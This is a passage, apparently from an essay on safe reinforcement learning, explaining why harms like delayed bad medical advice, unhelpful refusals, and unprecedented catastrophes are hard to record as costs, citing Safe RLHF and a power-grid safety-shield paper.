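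Harm to people is much harder to record. If someone follows a chatbot's bad advice about a medicine and falls ill a week later, the conversation log contains only the advice. Safe RLHF and similar methods use people's judgements of the text in place of the missing outcome. These judgements can catch obviously dangerous advice, but not harm that depends on facts the annotators don't know. Refusing to answer may also harm someone who needs urgent advice, and the log won't record that harm either.

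### Catastrophes without precedent

Engineers understand the causes of some catastrophes well enough to model them. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (2026) points out that overloaded lines or voltages outside their limits can set off cascading failures and large blackouts. Letting an agent cause blackouts to learn how to avoid them would be unacceptable, but grid operators can instead calculate line loads from a physical model. The paper adds a safety shield that checks the agent's actions during operation.

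If a catastrophe has never happened, there may be no past outcomes to learn from and no simulator that anyone has been able to check against reality. Until it happens, the agent records zero cost for every action, including those that make the catastrophe more likely. Afterward, the agent may no longer exist to learn from it, or the damage may be irreversible. People can set limits on warning signs, and an agent can learn to stay within them, but people have to rely on theory to claim that those signs precede the catastrophe.
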